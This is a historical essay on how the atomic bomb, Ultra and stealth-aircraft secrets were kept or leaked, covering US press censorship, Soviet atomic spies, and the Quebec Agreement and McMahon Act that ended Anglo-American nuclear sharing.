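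Most leaks came from carelessness. Employees responsible for them were usually reprimanded, reminded of the Espionage Act and warned not to do it again. According to the official history, the main reasons for keeping quiet were patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, ahead of any threat of punishment. Security officers could give few other reasons because they could not tell most workers what secret they were keeping.

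The Army also used harsher methods. When it caught people at the Berkeley laboratory passing information to Communists, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to follow suspects. Sabotage proved less of a danger than Groves had feared, and investigators never firmly traced any incident to an enemy. Someone, probably a disgruntled employee, drove nails through the covering of vital power cables at Oak Ridge.

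### The newspapers

The Office of Censorship ran a voluntary code for the American press. The office could ask editors not to print something and rebuke them if they did, but it could not fine them. In February 1943, Vannevar Bush proposed bringing atomic energy under the code. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief feared that a request would do more harm than good, but an official at the censorship office, a former newspaper editor, persuaded them that there was no other way.

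Officials had reason to hesitate before asking the press for silence, because they had to tell editors which subjects to avoid. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of censorship, asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission, "atom smashing", heavy water, cyclotrons or several elements, including uranium. Anyone who read the request as a clue could have learned more from it than from most of the leaks it was meant to prevent.

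The censors advised Groves to let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, because total silence about such large sites would have looked stranger. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford, made a bargain with the local papers in which he promised to give them usable news as it came up and to alert them when the secret broke, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Security staff also read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Even so, late in 1943 several Tennessee papers reported a general's remark that a secret weapon from the Oak Ridge works might end the war. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far.

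The worst lapse came on 13 March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* ran "Forbidden City", a story by its columnist John Raper, who had vacationed in New Mexico. Raper named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described the armed guards at its gate, and identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also repeated accounts that mechanics passed half-finished work to one another so that nobody completed a piece, and that people had heard tremendous explosions. Wellerstein thinks the explosions may have been tests for the plutonium bomb.

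Raper also got a lot wrong. He put Los Alamos east of Santa Fe instead of northwest, and thought that almost nobody could leave. He reported that many local people believed Oppenheimer was developing chemical weapons. The story he found most interesting was that the laboratory was building a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. He never mentioned an atomic bomb. Wellerstein argues that a competent spy could still have learned a lot from the article, because a secret site run by a theoretical physicist and full of explosions suggests only a few possibilities.

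After Raper's newspaper column about Los Alamos appeared, the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from running a follow-up about atom-smashing research on the West Coast, and Groves made sure that no other paper picked up the story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the columnist was in his sixties. Los Alamos's security chief thought that nobody could have prevented the leak, since thousands of construction workers had been through the site and Santa Fe was full of rumors. If German or Japanese intelligence saw the article, there is no sign that they acted on it. Wellerstein attributes much of this outcome to luck. He also judges that, just before the bomb's use, it was an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists that the Army was working on an atomic super-weapon.

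Officials could be heavy-handed even about minor publications. In 1945 two intelligence officers questioned Abe Krash, the student editor of the *Chicago Maroon*, about a profile of Compton, telling him it could alert enemy agents to military research in Chicago. Krash later called this preposterous, since anyone could walk into the university dining hall and see Fermi and Szilard having lunch.

### Bletchley Park and the stealth bases

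Bletchley Park kept its secret from the public far longer. Its staff worked in separate huts, each handling part of the task, and often had little idea what happened in the next one. Hut 6, for example, broke the German army and air force Enigma, and Hut 3 translated the messages and decided who should receive them. A 1942 security notice instructed staff not to talk about their work at meals, while traveling or by their own firesides. New arrivals signed the Official Secrets Act, which made it a crime to disclose official information without authority, whether or not they had signed.

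Thousands of them said nothing in public for about thirty years, and some never told their husbands, wives or parents. This evidence comes mostly from veterans who spoke with pride once they were allowed to. Those who had let the secret slip had less reason to mention it, so the accounts may leave out some leaks.

Lockheed and the Air Force relied more on remote sites to keep stealth aircraft secret. Lockheed tested its Have Blue prototype at Groom Lake, in the Nevada desert, and the Air Force later kept its F-117s at Tonopah, also in Nevada. The Air Force flew the pilots in on Mondays and home on Fridays, and for years it let them fly the aircraft only at night.

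Crashes were harder to hide than routine flights. In July 1986 an F-117 flew into a hillside near Bakersfield, California, killing its pilot. The Air Force closed off the area and refused to say what had crashed, but newspapers soon reported that it was a stealth fighter.

By then reporters had known for years that such an aircraft probably existed. They called it the F-19, because the Air Force seemed to have skipped that number, and magazines printed artists' impressions of it. In 1986 the Testor Corporation released a plastic model kit of the "F-19", which sold very well. Congressman Ron Wyden complained that a toy company was selling models of an aircraft he was not allowed to see.

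The kit was wrong about the plane's most important feature, its shape. It showed a smooth, rounded aircraft, whereas Lockheed had built the F-117 from flat panels that reflected radar waves away from their source. The press had found out that the plane existed, roughly what it was for and where it flew, but not the shape that made it hard to detect by radar. Raper had been in much the same position at Los Alamos.

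### What silence depended on

War made it easier to keep people silent, but it was not essential. The American physicists censored themselves in 1940, while their country was neutral, and the stealth engineers kept quiet in peacetime. Both groups, though, had a foreign enemy in mind. Szilard's arguments for secrecy hardly changed between 1939 and 1940, but by the summer of 1940 his colleagues had seen Germany defeat France.

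The wartime press code depended more on cooperation than on law, and a prosecution could do more damage than the original story. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* indicated that the US Navy had known of Japan's plan to attack Midway, which implied that the Navy had broken Japanese codes. According to the National Security Archive (2017), federal officials tried to bring charges under the Espionage Act but dropped the case, partly because they doubted that the newspaper had knowingly done wrong and partly because the Navy would not allow testimony that might confirm the secret to Japan.

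The law had more force against insiders, especially after the war. Gordon Welchman, who had run Hut 6, lost his American security clearance after publishing a book about its work in 1982, even though Ultra had been public knowledge for years. His former colleagues had no wartime operations to protect after 1945, so habit and fear of the Official Secrets Act probably explain more of their silence from then on than patriotism does.

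Isolation helped hide hardware but could also attract attention. Bletchley stayed secret even though the house stood beside a busy railway junction and many of the staff lodged with local families. Los Alamos was remote, but its fence and armed guards made Raper curious.

A shared purpose mattered most in keeping people quiet when they understood what they were hiding. Most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know enough to give away the main secret. But people who shared a purpose could still disagree about whether silence served it. Fermi and Joliot-Curie feared Hitler as much as Szilard did, yet both wanted to publish. Later, some of the scientists who knew most about the bomb decided it was right to tell the Soviet Union.

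## How foreign powers found out

A British civil servant gave the Soviet Union its first detailed news of the bomb. In July 1941 the MAUD committee's report went to a panel under Lord Hankey, a government minister whose private secretary, John Cairncross, was a Soviet agent. According to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, Cairncross began passing cabinet papers to his Soviet controller that June. Ord says he sent Moscow the summary of MAUD's findings in September.

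Cairncross admitted giving the Soviets decoded German messages but denied giving them atomic secrets. A letter in The New York Review of Books cites KGB documents that name the source as Donald Maclean, a diplomat code-named Leaf. The confusion may come from translation, because the Russian word for a leaf, *list*, is also how Russians spell the composer Liszt, and "Liszt" was Cairncross's code name. Wilson Center's *Venona London KGB*, a collection of Soviet cables that Western codebreakers later deciphered, includes one from 1 September 1941 whose source appears as "LEAF[LIST]", a person the codebreakers could not identify.

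The KGB's own files point to Cairncross as the first source. In *The Independent*, the journalist Burrell quotes a memorandum by Pavel Fitin, the wartime head of Soviet foreign intelligence, that credits Cairncross with supplying the first atomic material, at the end of 1941. Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, a former KGB officer's notes from the atomic file, records that Moscow asked for a report about uranium-235 to be checked through "Liszt". That December he failed to find out why two American scientists had visited Britain.

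Moscow had the secret but was slow to act on it. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the 1941 reports were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Stalin approved a small bomb program only in late 1942 or early 1943.

### What the scientists passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb program in May 1941 and offered his help to the Soviets. Ord thinks Fuchs may have been the source of two discoveries that reached Moscow in March 1943. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944.

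Soviet physicists had considered only nuclear reactors with a uniform mixture of uranium and a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. They had calculated that these would work only with enriched uranium, which they did not have. Then they learned that the Americans and British were using ordinary uranium. They needed little more than this knowledge to look at other layouts and almost immediately find the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator.

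The other discovery was that such a reactor would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is much easier than separating two forms of uranium from each other. But a plutonium bomb needs a difficult design called implosion, in which shaped explosives, known as lenses, squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once.

Several people at Los Alamos gave this design to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in October 1944 and said the Soviet Union needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the lenses, passed on details of them and a part from the triggering mechanism. Harry Gold, a courier, collected material from Fuchs and Greenglass in New Mexico in June 1945, several weeks before the first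 test. Fuchs supplied a much fuller description that autumn.

The Soviets recruited George Koval, an American, while he was living in their country, and in 1944 he became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Probably in 1945, he reported on the initiator, a device at the center of the bomb that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction.

The table compares when the Allies reached each result with when Moscow learned of it. Most of the Moscow dates are Ord's.

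| What Moscow learned | When the Allies had it | When Moscow had it | Probable source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible | July 1941 | September to December 1941 | Cairncross | 2 to 5 months |
| A reactor can run on ordinary uranium | July 1939 (lattice idea); December 1942 (working reactor) | March 1943 | Perhaps Fuchs | 3 months from the working reactor, 3 years 8 months from the idea |
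| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | Perhaps Fuchs | 2 years 10 months |
| Implosion is a promising method | Spring 1943 (proposal); August 1944 (main plan) | October 1944 to March 1945 | Hall or Fuchs | 2 to 7 months from the plan, up to 2 years from the proposal |
| Details of the implosion bomb | Early 1945 | June to October 1945 | Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass | Roughly 3 to 8 months |

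It is unclear when Moscow learned of implosion. Ord says Hall described the bomb in detail in October 1944, but elsewhere dates Moscow's first important news of the method to March 1945.

### A spy who never existed and one who stayed hidden

Ord's list of spies includes "Perseus", an unknown physicist who was said to have supplied summaries of 237 American research papers in spring 1943 but was almost certainly fictitious. He appeared in KGB officers' accounts in the early 1990s, when the agency was claiming much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that he was disinformation to protect Hall, who was still alive and whose spying was not yet public. The story mixed parts of Hall's career with details that could not fit him. The stolen papers may still have been real. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* mentions a source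 of plutonium data whom nobody has identified.

Klehr and Haynes also found a real spy whom historians had missed. Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and helped to monitor the first test. In 1955 a communist lawyer explained to a colleague why Seborer had fled to Moscow. He wrote that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. The colleague was an FBI informant, and the story stayed in the FBI's files until the two historians published it in 2019. The lawyer's note is weak evidence of what Seborer gave away, and Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

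### What the Army believed

The Army noticed very little of this at the time. Its internal history claimed that quick action in each case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that the page containing this claim became public only after someone noticed it was missing from the declassified history. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, noted that the latest intelligence documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. The total eventually reached around 10,000.

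Groves later said that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. The FBI and Army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and disliked each other. The project also needed nearly every good physicist it could get, and many of them sympathized with the Soviet Union, so strict political vetting would have excluded talented people.

British scientists were no better informed. Max Perutz recalled in the London Review of Books that news of the first Soviet test in 1949 stunned him and his colleagues. They had believed that Stalin first heard of the bomb from Truman at the Potsdam conference in 1945, but by then the Soviet government had known of it for almost four years. A government or company that believes it has kept a secret may not have caught the people who gave it away.

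American investigators identified the spies largely by deciphering Soviet cables, and they wanted to keep that ability secret too. Hall refused to confess, and the government would not reveal its evidence in court, so he went free. The public learned what he had done only in 1995.

### The missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that there was an American nuclear program without help from spies. He had published the discovery that uranium-238 sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he looked through foreign journals and saw that nobody had cited his result. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that Flerov noticed nobody was publishing on the subject at all and concluded that the Americans must be working on it in secret. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

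The Soviets more plausibly inferred a secret program from the missing fission papers in 1942 than in 1940, the date Ord gives, because American censorship of those papers became effective only in the summer of 1940 and the gap would have taken time to notice. By 1942 Soviet intelligence already had the British findings, but Flerov's letter was still useful because his evidence did not depend on an agent who might be lying. Stalin could learn from the letter that a program probably existed, but not how to build a bomb.

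The Americans probably could not have avoided giving this clue. Continuing to publish harmless fission papers might have hidden the gap for longer, but the physicists who usually wrote them were busy with other work.

### Feasibility as a secret

One of the most important facts about the bomb was that it could be built at all. Before 1945, a government had to decide whether to fund a program without knowing whether it would work, or whether it would take years or decades. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay.

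Suppose a bomb would be worth *V* to a country, the program would cost *C*, and its chance of success is *p*. The program is worth starting only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. A cautious minister who thought *p* was one in twenty would need *V* to be more than twenty times *C*, but one who knew that another country had already succeeded would need *V* to be only a little larger than *C*.

Stolen documents could raise *p*, but they might be false, as Beria suspected. In September 1944, Kurchatov had thousands of pages of intelligence but was still pleading with Beria for more support, according to the Wilson Center. The Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima. Any other government could now be sure that the physics worked and that a rich country could do the engineering within a few years. The Americans could not use the bomb without revealing this, however well they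 protected the design. Other governments learned a good deal more from Smyth's official account.

### Why Germany missed it

Germany had the strongest motive to find out about the bomb and learned almost nothing. After its defeat, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, most of those who spoke did not believe it. Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret."

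The transcripts are difficult to rely on because only an English translation survives and the scientists may have suspected that the rooms were bugged. Kurt Diebner, who had run a separate part of the German program, said almost nothing. Heisenberg remembered an official asking him in 1944 about a rumor that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Wellerstein concludes that scraps of information may have reached German intelligence but that the leading scientists were genuinely surprised.

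A better clue dates from early 1945, when German intelligence radioed questions to an agent in the United States without realizing the FBI controlled him. The Germans asked where the Americans were making heavy water and how laboratories protected people from neutrons. They did not ask about enriching uranium, and they seem not to have known the Americans had built huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water. Wellerstein thinks whoever wrote the questions may have wanted help with a German reactor.

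Groves had used captured German agents to mislead Berlin the year before. His security staff wanted to tell Berlin that nobody in America was working on atomic energy. According to his biographer Stan Norris, Groves instead named a few academics who had nothing to do with the project, because he thought a small effort would be more believable than none.

The German physicists also assumed that they were ahead. They expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war, so they had little reason to look for signs that others had overtaken them. At Farm Hall, Hahn remarked on the absence of fission papers from the journals, but only after Hiroshima. Flerov had asked about their absence three years earlier, and Hahn could have read the same journals.

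### How close behind a rival would be

Ord's estimate that key ideas leaked within about two months to two years is a reasonable summary of the Soviet case, but the delay depends on the starting point chosen. The Soviets learned of the British findings after two months and of plutonium after nearly three years. For reactors, the delay was three months counting from the first working reactor, or almost four years counting from Szilard's and Fermi's first ideas about the layout. The Soviets learned of advances sooner once they had agents in the right places.

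Ord infers from the Soviet success that rivals would follow close behind, but he admits that this success may have been unusual, and there are good reasons to think it was. The Soviet Union had built its spy networks before the war, and its ideology appealed to many educated people in the West. One student estimated that around 150 people at Cambridge University alone belonged to communist cells. The Soviet Union was also an ally, so it could openly ask for reactor materials under Lend-Lease, the program that supplied America's allies. It requested a kilogram of purified uranium, among other things, and the Americans sent some that was deliberately impure. Germany and Japan had none of these advantages and seem to have learned little.

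The Soviet Union could also understand what it stole. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of its program, stresses that the country already had strong schools of physics and chemistry. He reports estimates that it would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean espionage saved two or three years. Ord says the usual estimate is one or two. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists rechecked everything so laboriously. They were careful because the program's leaders expected that they might be killed if a test failed. Gordin accepts that the stolen material removed much uncertainty.

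*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, because checking a design should be easier than inventing one. That seems right, and having the same design from two spies made the checking easier still. The design also suited the materials the Soviets had, because the Americans and British controlled most of the world's good uranium ore, and the poorer Soviet ore was better suited to making plutonium than to separating uranium-235.

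But the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year, roughly the time some historians think all the spying saved. Ord's inference therefore also assumes that a rival who has the ideas can quickly put them to use. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying on AI would matter most if progress depended on a few abstract insights, and less if it depended mainly on building larger systems with more computing power.

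### Ultra and stealth

Cairncross also gave away Ultra, Britain's other great secret. *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* records that he moved to Bletchley Park in August 1942. There he took decrypted German messages and passed them to Moscow. This could have ruined Ultra, because the Germans were reading some Soviet ciphers and might have found the material in them. Ultra survived partly because the Soviet Union also wanted Germany to keep using its machines. The Germans never accepted that Enigma had been broken, so Ultra stayed useful against them for more than two years after the Soviet Union, a British ally, had stolen the secret.

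Money motivated most of the known attempts to steal stealth secrets. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was in financial trouble when he befriended a neighbor, Marian Zacharski, who turned out to be a Polish intelligence officer. From the late 1970s until his arrest in 1981, Bell sold him documents for more than $100,000. They covered several weapons and a hard-to-detect "quiet" radar meant for aircraft such as the stealth bomber. Poland shared what it got with Moscow.

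In 1984, Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop who was deep in debt, tried to sell documents on stealth technology to the Soviets for $25,000. The men he met were FBI agents posing as KGB officers, and he was sentenced to life in prison.

The Soviet Union had less need to steal the theory of stealth, which came largely from the published work of its own physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. His 1962 book on how waves scatter from objects corrected the standard method, which predicted reflections from flat surfaces well but was inaccurate near the edges. The Soviet authorities let him publish it because they saw no military value in the work. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, used it to write a program that calculated the radar cross-section of shapes made from flat panels, so Lockheed could compare designs before building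 them. Northrop's engineers also used Ufimtsev's theory. Soviet designers could have read the book before the Americans did, but the Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service.

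## What allies were told: the Quebec Agreement, the McMahon Act and Britain's exclusion

Roosevelt had secretly promised Britain in writing that the United States would share its work on the atomic bomb, so Britain had less need than the Soviet Union to spy on the American program. After the war, Congress outlawed this sharing without knowing what he had promised. Britain, which had been ahead in 1941, then built its own bomb without American help.

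### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a six-page memorandum on how a uranium bomb could work. *Crucial?* (Lee 2022) credits the memorandum with allowing British scientists to talk to the Americans as equals. By the time of the MAUD report in July 1941 the British were ahead of the Americans, and in October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly.

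Churchill took about two months to send a friendly but vague reply. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep a secret. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that whoever owned a bomb plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbor, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy," so he wanted the plant in Britain or, at worst, in Canada.

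Britain could not build an atomic bomb on its own. Brown points out in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that a year after the MAUD report, the country lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset" and recommended a merger while the Americans still wanted one. By then the US Army was taking over the American program, and its leaders saw less and less need for a partner.

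Churchill thought he had already settled the matter in June 1942, when he and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, to share everything. But they wrote nothing down, which the International Churchill Society (2013) remarks left the Americans running the project free "to be, or pretend to be, ignorant of the sharing policy."

### The restriction of January 1943

Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for clear instructions on what to tell the British. Roosevelt approved a restrictive policy at the end of December, and James Conant, Bush's deputy, explained it to the British in January 1943. The Americans would share information only with people who needed it and could use it to help win the present war. Britain could claim to need little under this rule because it had no large plants under construction, although the rule sounded even-handed.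 It would receive no information about the electromagnetic method of separating uranium or the design of the bomb.

Bush defended the policy on security grounds, arguing that sharing information for postwar use would increase the risk of leaks without helping to win the war. The International Churchill Society also reports that Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, explained the policy differently to the British ambassador, saying that some American officials expected to return to jobs in big business and wanted to keep control of atomic energy's commercial uses. The Americans suspected the same motive in the British, whose program was run by Wallace Akers, an executive on loan from the chemical company ICI.

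Churchill complained in a telegram to Hopkins on 16 February 1943 that the War Department wanted to know about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs." Hopkins asked for details. Churchill sent a history of the whole relationship, then asked again three weeks later, and Hopkins promised an answer soon. The State Department's *List of papers* from that spring shows that in mid-April Hopkins was still promising an answer, now by the following Monday.

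The confusion grew worse when Churchill and Roosevelt dealt with the question themselves. On 25 May Cherwell met Hopkins and Bush in Washington and admitted that Britain wanted the information partly to make its own bombs after the war. The next day Churchill telegraphed Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, which holds the telegram, the agreement rested on the understanding that the weapon would be ready to use in the current war.

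Bush was responsible for carrying out this promise but did not know about it for almost two months. Roosevelt apparently first heard about Cherwell's admission when he met Bush on 24 June, according to an editor's note to Bush's memorandum of the meeting. Bush left believing that the restrictions would stay. On 20 July the president ordered him in writing to "renew" the full exchange. By then Bush was in London, and the cable reached him garbled, with "review" in place of "renew".

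### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec

Bush and Stimson met Churchill in London that July, and Churchill offered terms that became the Quebec Agreement. He and Roosevelt signed it on 19 August 1943. In the preamble, which appears in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they reasoned that pooling British and American talent would produce a bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. They agreed on five points:

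- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other. Churchill later conceded that this might look like a joke between close allies, but he had meant it to show that the agreement would outlast the war.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent, so Britain had a veto over American use.
- Neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent. This later embarrassed Britain, which had made its own agreements with French scientists.
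- The president would decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would supervise the collaboration.

The fifth point set three levels of information exchange. Arneson quotes the rules in full in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history. The committee's members and their technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists in the two countries working on the same part of the problem could have "full and effective interchange". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve whatever special arrangements seemed likely to speed up work on the bomb.

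The last rule mattered most for the future, because a country that wanted its own bomb would have to know how to build and run the plants. It also let Groves be unhelpful. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), writes that Groves controlled the exchange even when he had to carry out the agreement. About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos and learned a great deal about the weapon, but Groves kept the British team away from the plutonium works at Hanford.

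Churchill sent Canada's prime minister a copy of the Quebec Agreement on the day it was signed, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. The agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but Congress did not find out until 1947. Roosevelt had made it an executive agreement, which the president can sign on his own authority, rather than a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

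### The lost promise and the British consent

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park and initialed a short aide-mémoire. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and seeking international control of it. They also agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. This promise went much further than the one at Quebec, which both sides could read as a wartime arrangement.

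Roosevelt did not tell his advisers what he had signed, and after he died in April 1945 the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. To learn the exact terms of Roosevelt's promise, Secretary of War Stimson had to ask for a copy from the British, who stood to benefit from it. Churchill's letter to him that July enclosed a photograph of the note, which a "trusted officer" had flown to the Potsdam conference.

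The usual explanation for the misfiling is that a clerk mistook "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, for naval equipment and filed the note with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Fandom's *Quebec Agreement* quotes the memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, on this. The same article claims that Stimson learned of the note only after the war, but Churchill's letter shows that Stimson knew of it earlier.

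The American government honored the consent clause in 1945. On 30 April Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, calls what followed uneventful. Churchill and Anderson mainly discussed the proper form for giving consent, and Churchill initialed the consent on 1 July without consulting his Cabinet. The committee's minutes of 4 July, twelve days before the first test, record that both governments had agreed to use the weapon against Japan.

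Stimson's officials asked for Britain's consent to use the bomb because he and the others on the committee knew that the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had signed, required it. Churchill was very unlikely to refuse, since the Americans had paid for nearly everything and would do the bombing, and he wanted their help after the war.

### The McMahon Act

In November 1945 Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, went to Washington to arrange for the partnership to continue in peacetime. He, Truman and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a one-page memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They left the Combined Policy Committee to work out what this meant.

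The secrecy of the Quebec Agreement soon caused a problem for the committee. Article 102 of the new United Nations Charter required members to register their international agreements with the UN, which would then publish them. The American members argued that any revision of the Quebec Agreement would count as a new agreement, and they feared that publishing it would damage the UN's talks on controlling atomic energy. The British suggested recording the new terms only in the committee's minutes, but the Americans replied that this would need registering too.

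The Americans' second objection was to Britain's announced plan to build large reactors to make plutonium. They did not want such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In the long exchange of telegrams that followed, which Arneson describes, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own plants for the sake of the war and was owed help in starting again. He complained that the Americans were much keener to cooperate on uranium supplies, which benefited them, than on matters that benefited Britain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him it meant helping to build reactors, and that he would not have signed on that understanding.

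Acheson's memorandum to Truman of 6 May 1946 shows that Attlee had also urged Canada to support his reading of the phrase. The appeal made no difference, and by then Congress was close to settling the question by law.

The McMahon Act took its name from Brien McMahon, a Connecticut senator who chaired the Senate's special committee on atomic energy. Congress mainly argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control the American program. According to Atomic Archive, the Senate approved the act on 1 June 1946, the House approved it on 20 July and Truman signed it on 1 August.

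The McMahon Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed restricted data to others with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanging information about industrial uses with other nations, with no exception for Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

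McMahon's first draft would have allowed more sharing of scientific information. His committee tightened it in the spring of 1946, after Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May.

### Would McMahon have acted differently?

Churchill thought telling Congress about the Quebec Agreement would have saved the partnership. He published the agreement on 5 April 1954, in a House of Commons debate on the hydrogen bomb, and blamed Attlee's government for losing what he had negotiated. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, he said he had shown McMahon the document two years earlier. He claimed McMahon had replied at once: "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

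The evidence for this remark is thin, because Churchill was its only source, he was in the middle of a bitter party quarrel, and McMahon was dead. Nine days later, in another Hansard (1954) report, Churchill gave the place and date as the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. McMahon may well have said it, but he was talking to a visiting prime minister who had just handed him an embarrassing document, and politeness may have led him to exaggerate.

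Churchill supported the story with a public statement in which McMahon said that "a series of unfortunate circumstances" had kept the wartime agreements from his committee. He told the Commons that McMahon had made it when Britain successfully tested an atomic bomb in Australia, but the test took place in October 1952 and McMahon had died in July. The Spectator's *Atomic Competition* (1952) had reported the statement on 22 February, so it is genuine, but Churchill misdated it. It is also weaker than the private remark, because McMahon regretted that his committee had worked without the facts and suggested rethinking the whole subject, but did not say that he would have dropped the Act.

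He probably could not have saved the exchange even if he had wanted to. Truman had already refused to help with British reactors before the Act made such help illegal. Attlee insisted in the 1954 debate that the administration had been "fully prepared" to keep its word until the Senate stopped it, but the telegrams that Arneson summarizes do not support this.

In WGBH's interview *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a British negotiator (evidently Roger Makins, the Combined Policy Committee's joint secretary) was also "very doubtful" that disclosure would have changed anything. He recalled that many members of Congress believed atomic energy was an American secret that they could keep. When senior legislators learned of the agreement in 1947, they became less generous. Arneson's annex to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) describes Senators Arthur Vandenberg and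 Bourke Hickenlooper as "very disturbed" that Britain had a veto over the bomb. They pressed the administration to remove the veto.

The senators' reaction is an imperfect guide to what Congress would have done a year earlier. By 1947 relations with the Soviet Union were worse, the Republicans controlled both houses, and the senators may have resented learning of the deal so late. If Truman had told McMahon's committee about the deal in early 1946, the most likely result would have been a narrower ban, perhaps with some provision for wartime partners, but probably not full exchange.

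Congress's ignorance still mattered, because legislators who knew of the agreement would have had to reject it openly or make an exception for it. The British could not easily tell them. Makins said the embassy did not know that the administration had not told Congress, and that lobbying senators without the State Department's knowledge would have been delicate. In 1954 Herbert Morrison, a former minister, asked Churchill whether he really thought Attlee should have broken faith and published a secret agreement. Churchill had wanted to publish it in 1951 but held back when Truman asked him not to.

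The agreement was not kept perfectly secret, either. In 1951 a member of Parliament told the Commons that he had disclosed details of it there on 30 October 1945, nine months before the Act became law, and that he had got into a great deal of trouble for it (Hansard, 1951). Evidently his 1945 speech never reached McMahon's committee, or nobody there understood what it meant.

### Britain builds its own bomb

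Attlee made the decision to build a British bomb much as Roosevelt had run his program, with a few trusted people and no public discussion. He and five other ministers approved it on 8 January 1947, and the full Cabinet did not discuss it. Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two main economic ministers, had objected the previous October to the cost of a uranium separation plant, and Attlee left them out of the January meeting.

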